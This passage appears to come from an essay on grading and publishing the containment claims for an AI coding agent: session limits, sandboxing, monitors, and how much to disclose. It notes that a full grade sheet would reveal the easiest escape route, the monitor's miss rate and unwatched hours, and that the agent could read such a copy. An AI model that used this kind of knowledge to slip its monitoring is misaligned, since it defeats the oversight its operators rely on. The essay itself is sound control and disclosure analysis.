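The company may be able to keep the agent running in the meantime by narrowing the claim so that the existing evidence covers more of it. It could run ten sessions a day instead of 100, end them all when staff go home, and give the agent only the part of the source code it is working on. If even the narrower claim has no support and the asset is something like the customer database, the company should wait for the test before running the agent.

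### Publishing grades

Customers whose data is in the database have an interest in seeing the sheet. Publishing the grade also lets outsiders find mistakes in it and discourages a company from calling its agent "sandboxed" without giving details. Publication should give an adversary little help, because the grader has followed Kerckhoffs's principle and already assumed that the adversary knows how the measures work.

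The EU scheme publishes every certificate, its current status and a report on the evaluation. Since the 2025 amendment, it has also had to publish the security target, the document containing the manufacturer's claims. This lets buyers check whether the certificate covers the whole product or only part of it.

But besides the method, the full sheet includes the easiest way out, the monitor's miss rate and the fact that nobody stops the sessions on a Saturday night. Kerckhoffs's principle is a good rule for designing measures, but the real adversary may know less than the grader assumed. An outsider who plants instructions could use the sheet to choose a target, and the agent might come across a public copy. Publication may also tempt the company to grade itself more gently or test less, since it can't be embarrassed by a hole nobody has found.

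The Frontier Model Forum recommends sharing enough detail to help defenders but not enough to guide attackers. The EU scheme requires manufacturers to report flaws that probably affect a certificate, but the details of how to exploit them stay confidential.

The software company could draw the line in much the same place. It could publish each claim with the adversary it assumes, the joint strength and confidence, the hours of testing, who did the testing and the expiry date. It would withhold the routes, the monitor's misses and the staff rota, but show them confidentially to large customers and outside reviewers. If a claim fails, publishing the failure while uploads are still open would invite an attack, but leaving the claim off the list would mislead customers. The company could list the claim as "no current grade" on the day of the test, then publish the failure once it has blocked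 uploads and somebody has checked the fix.
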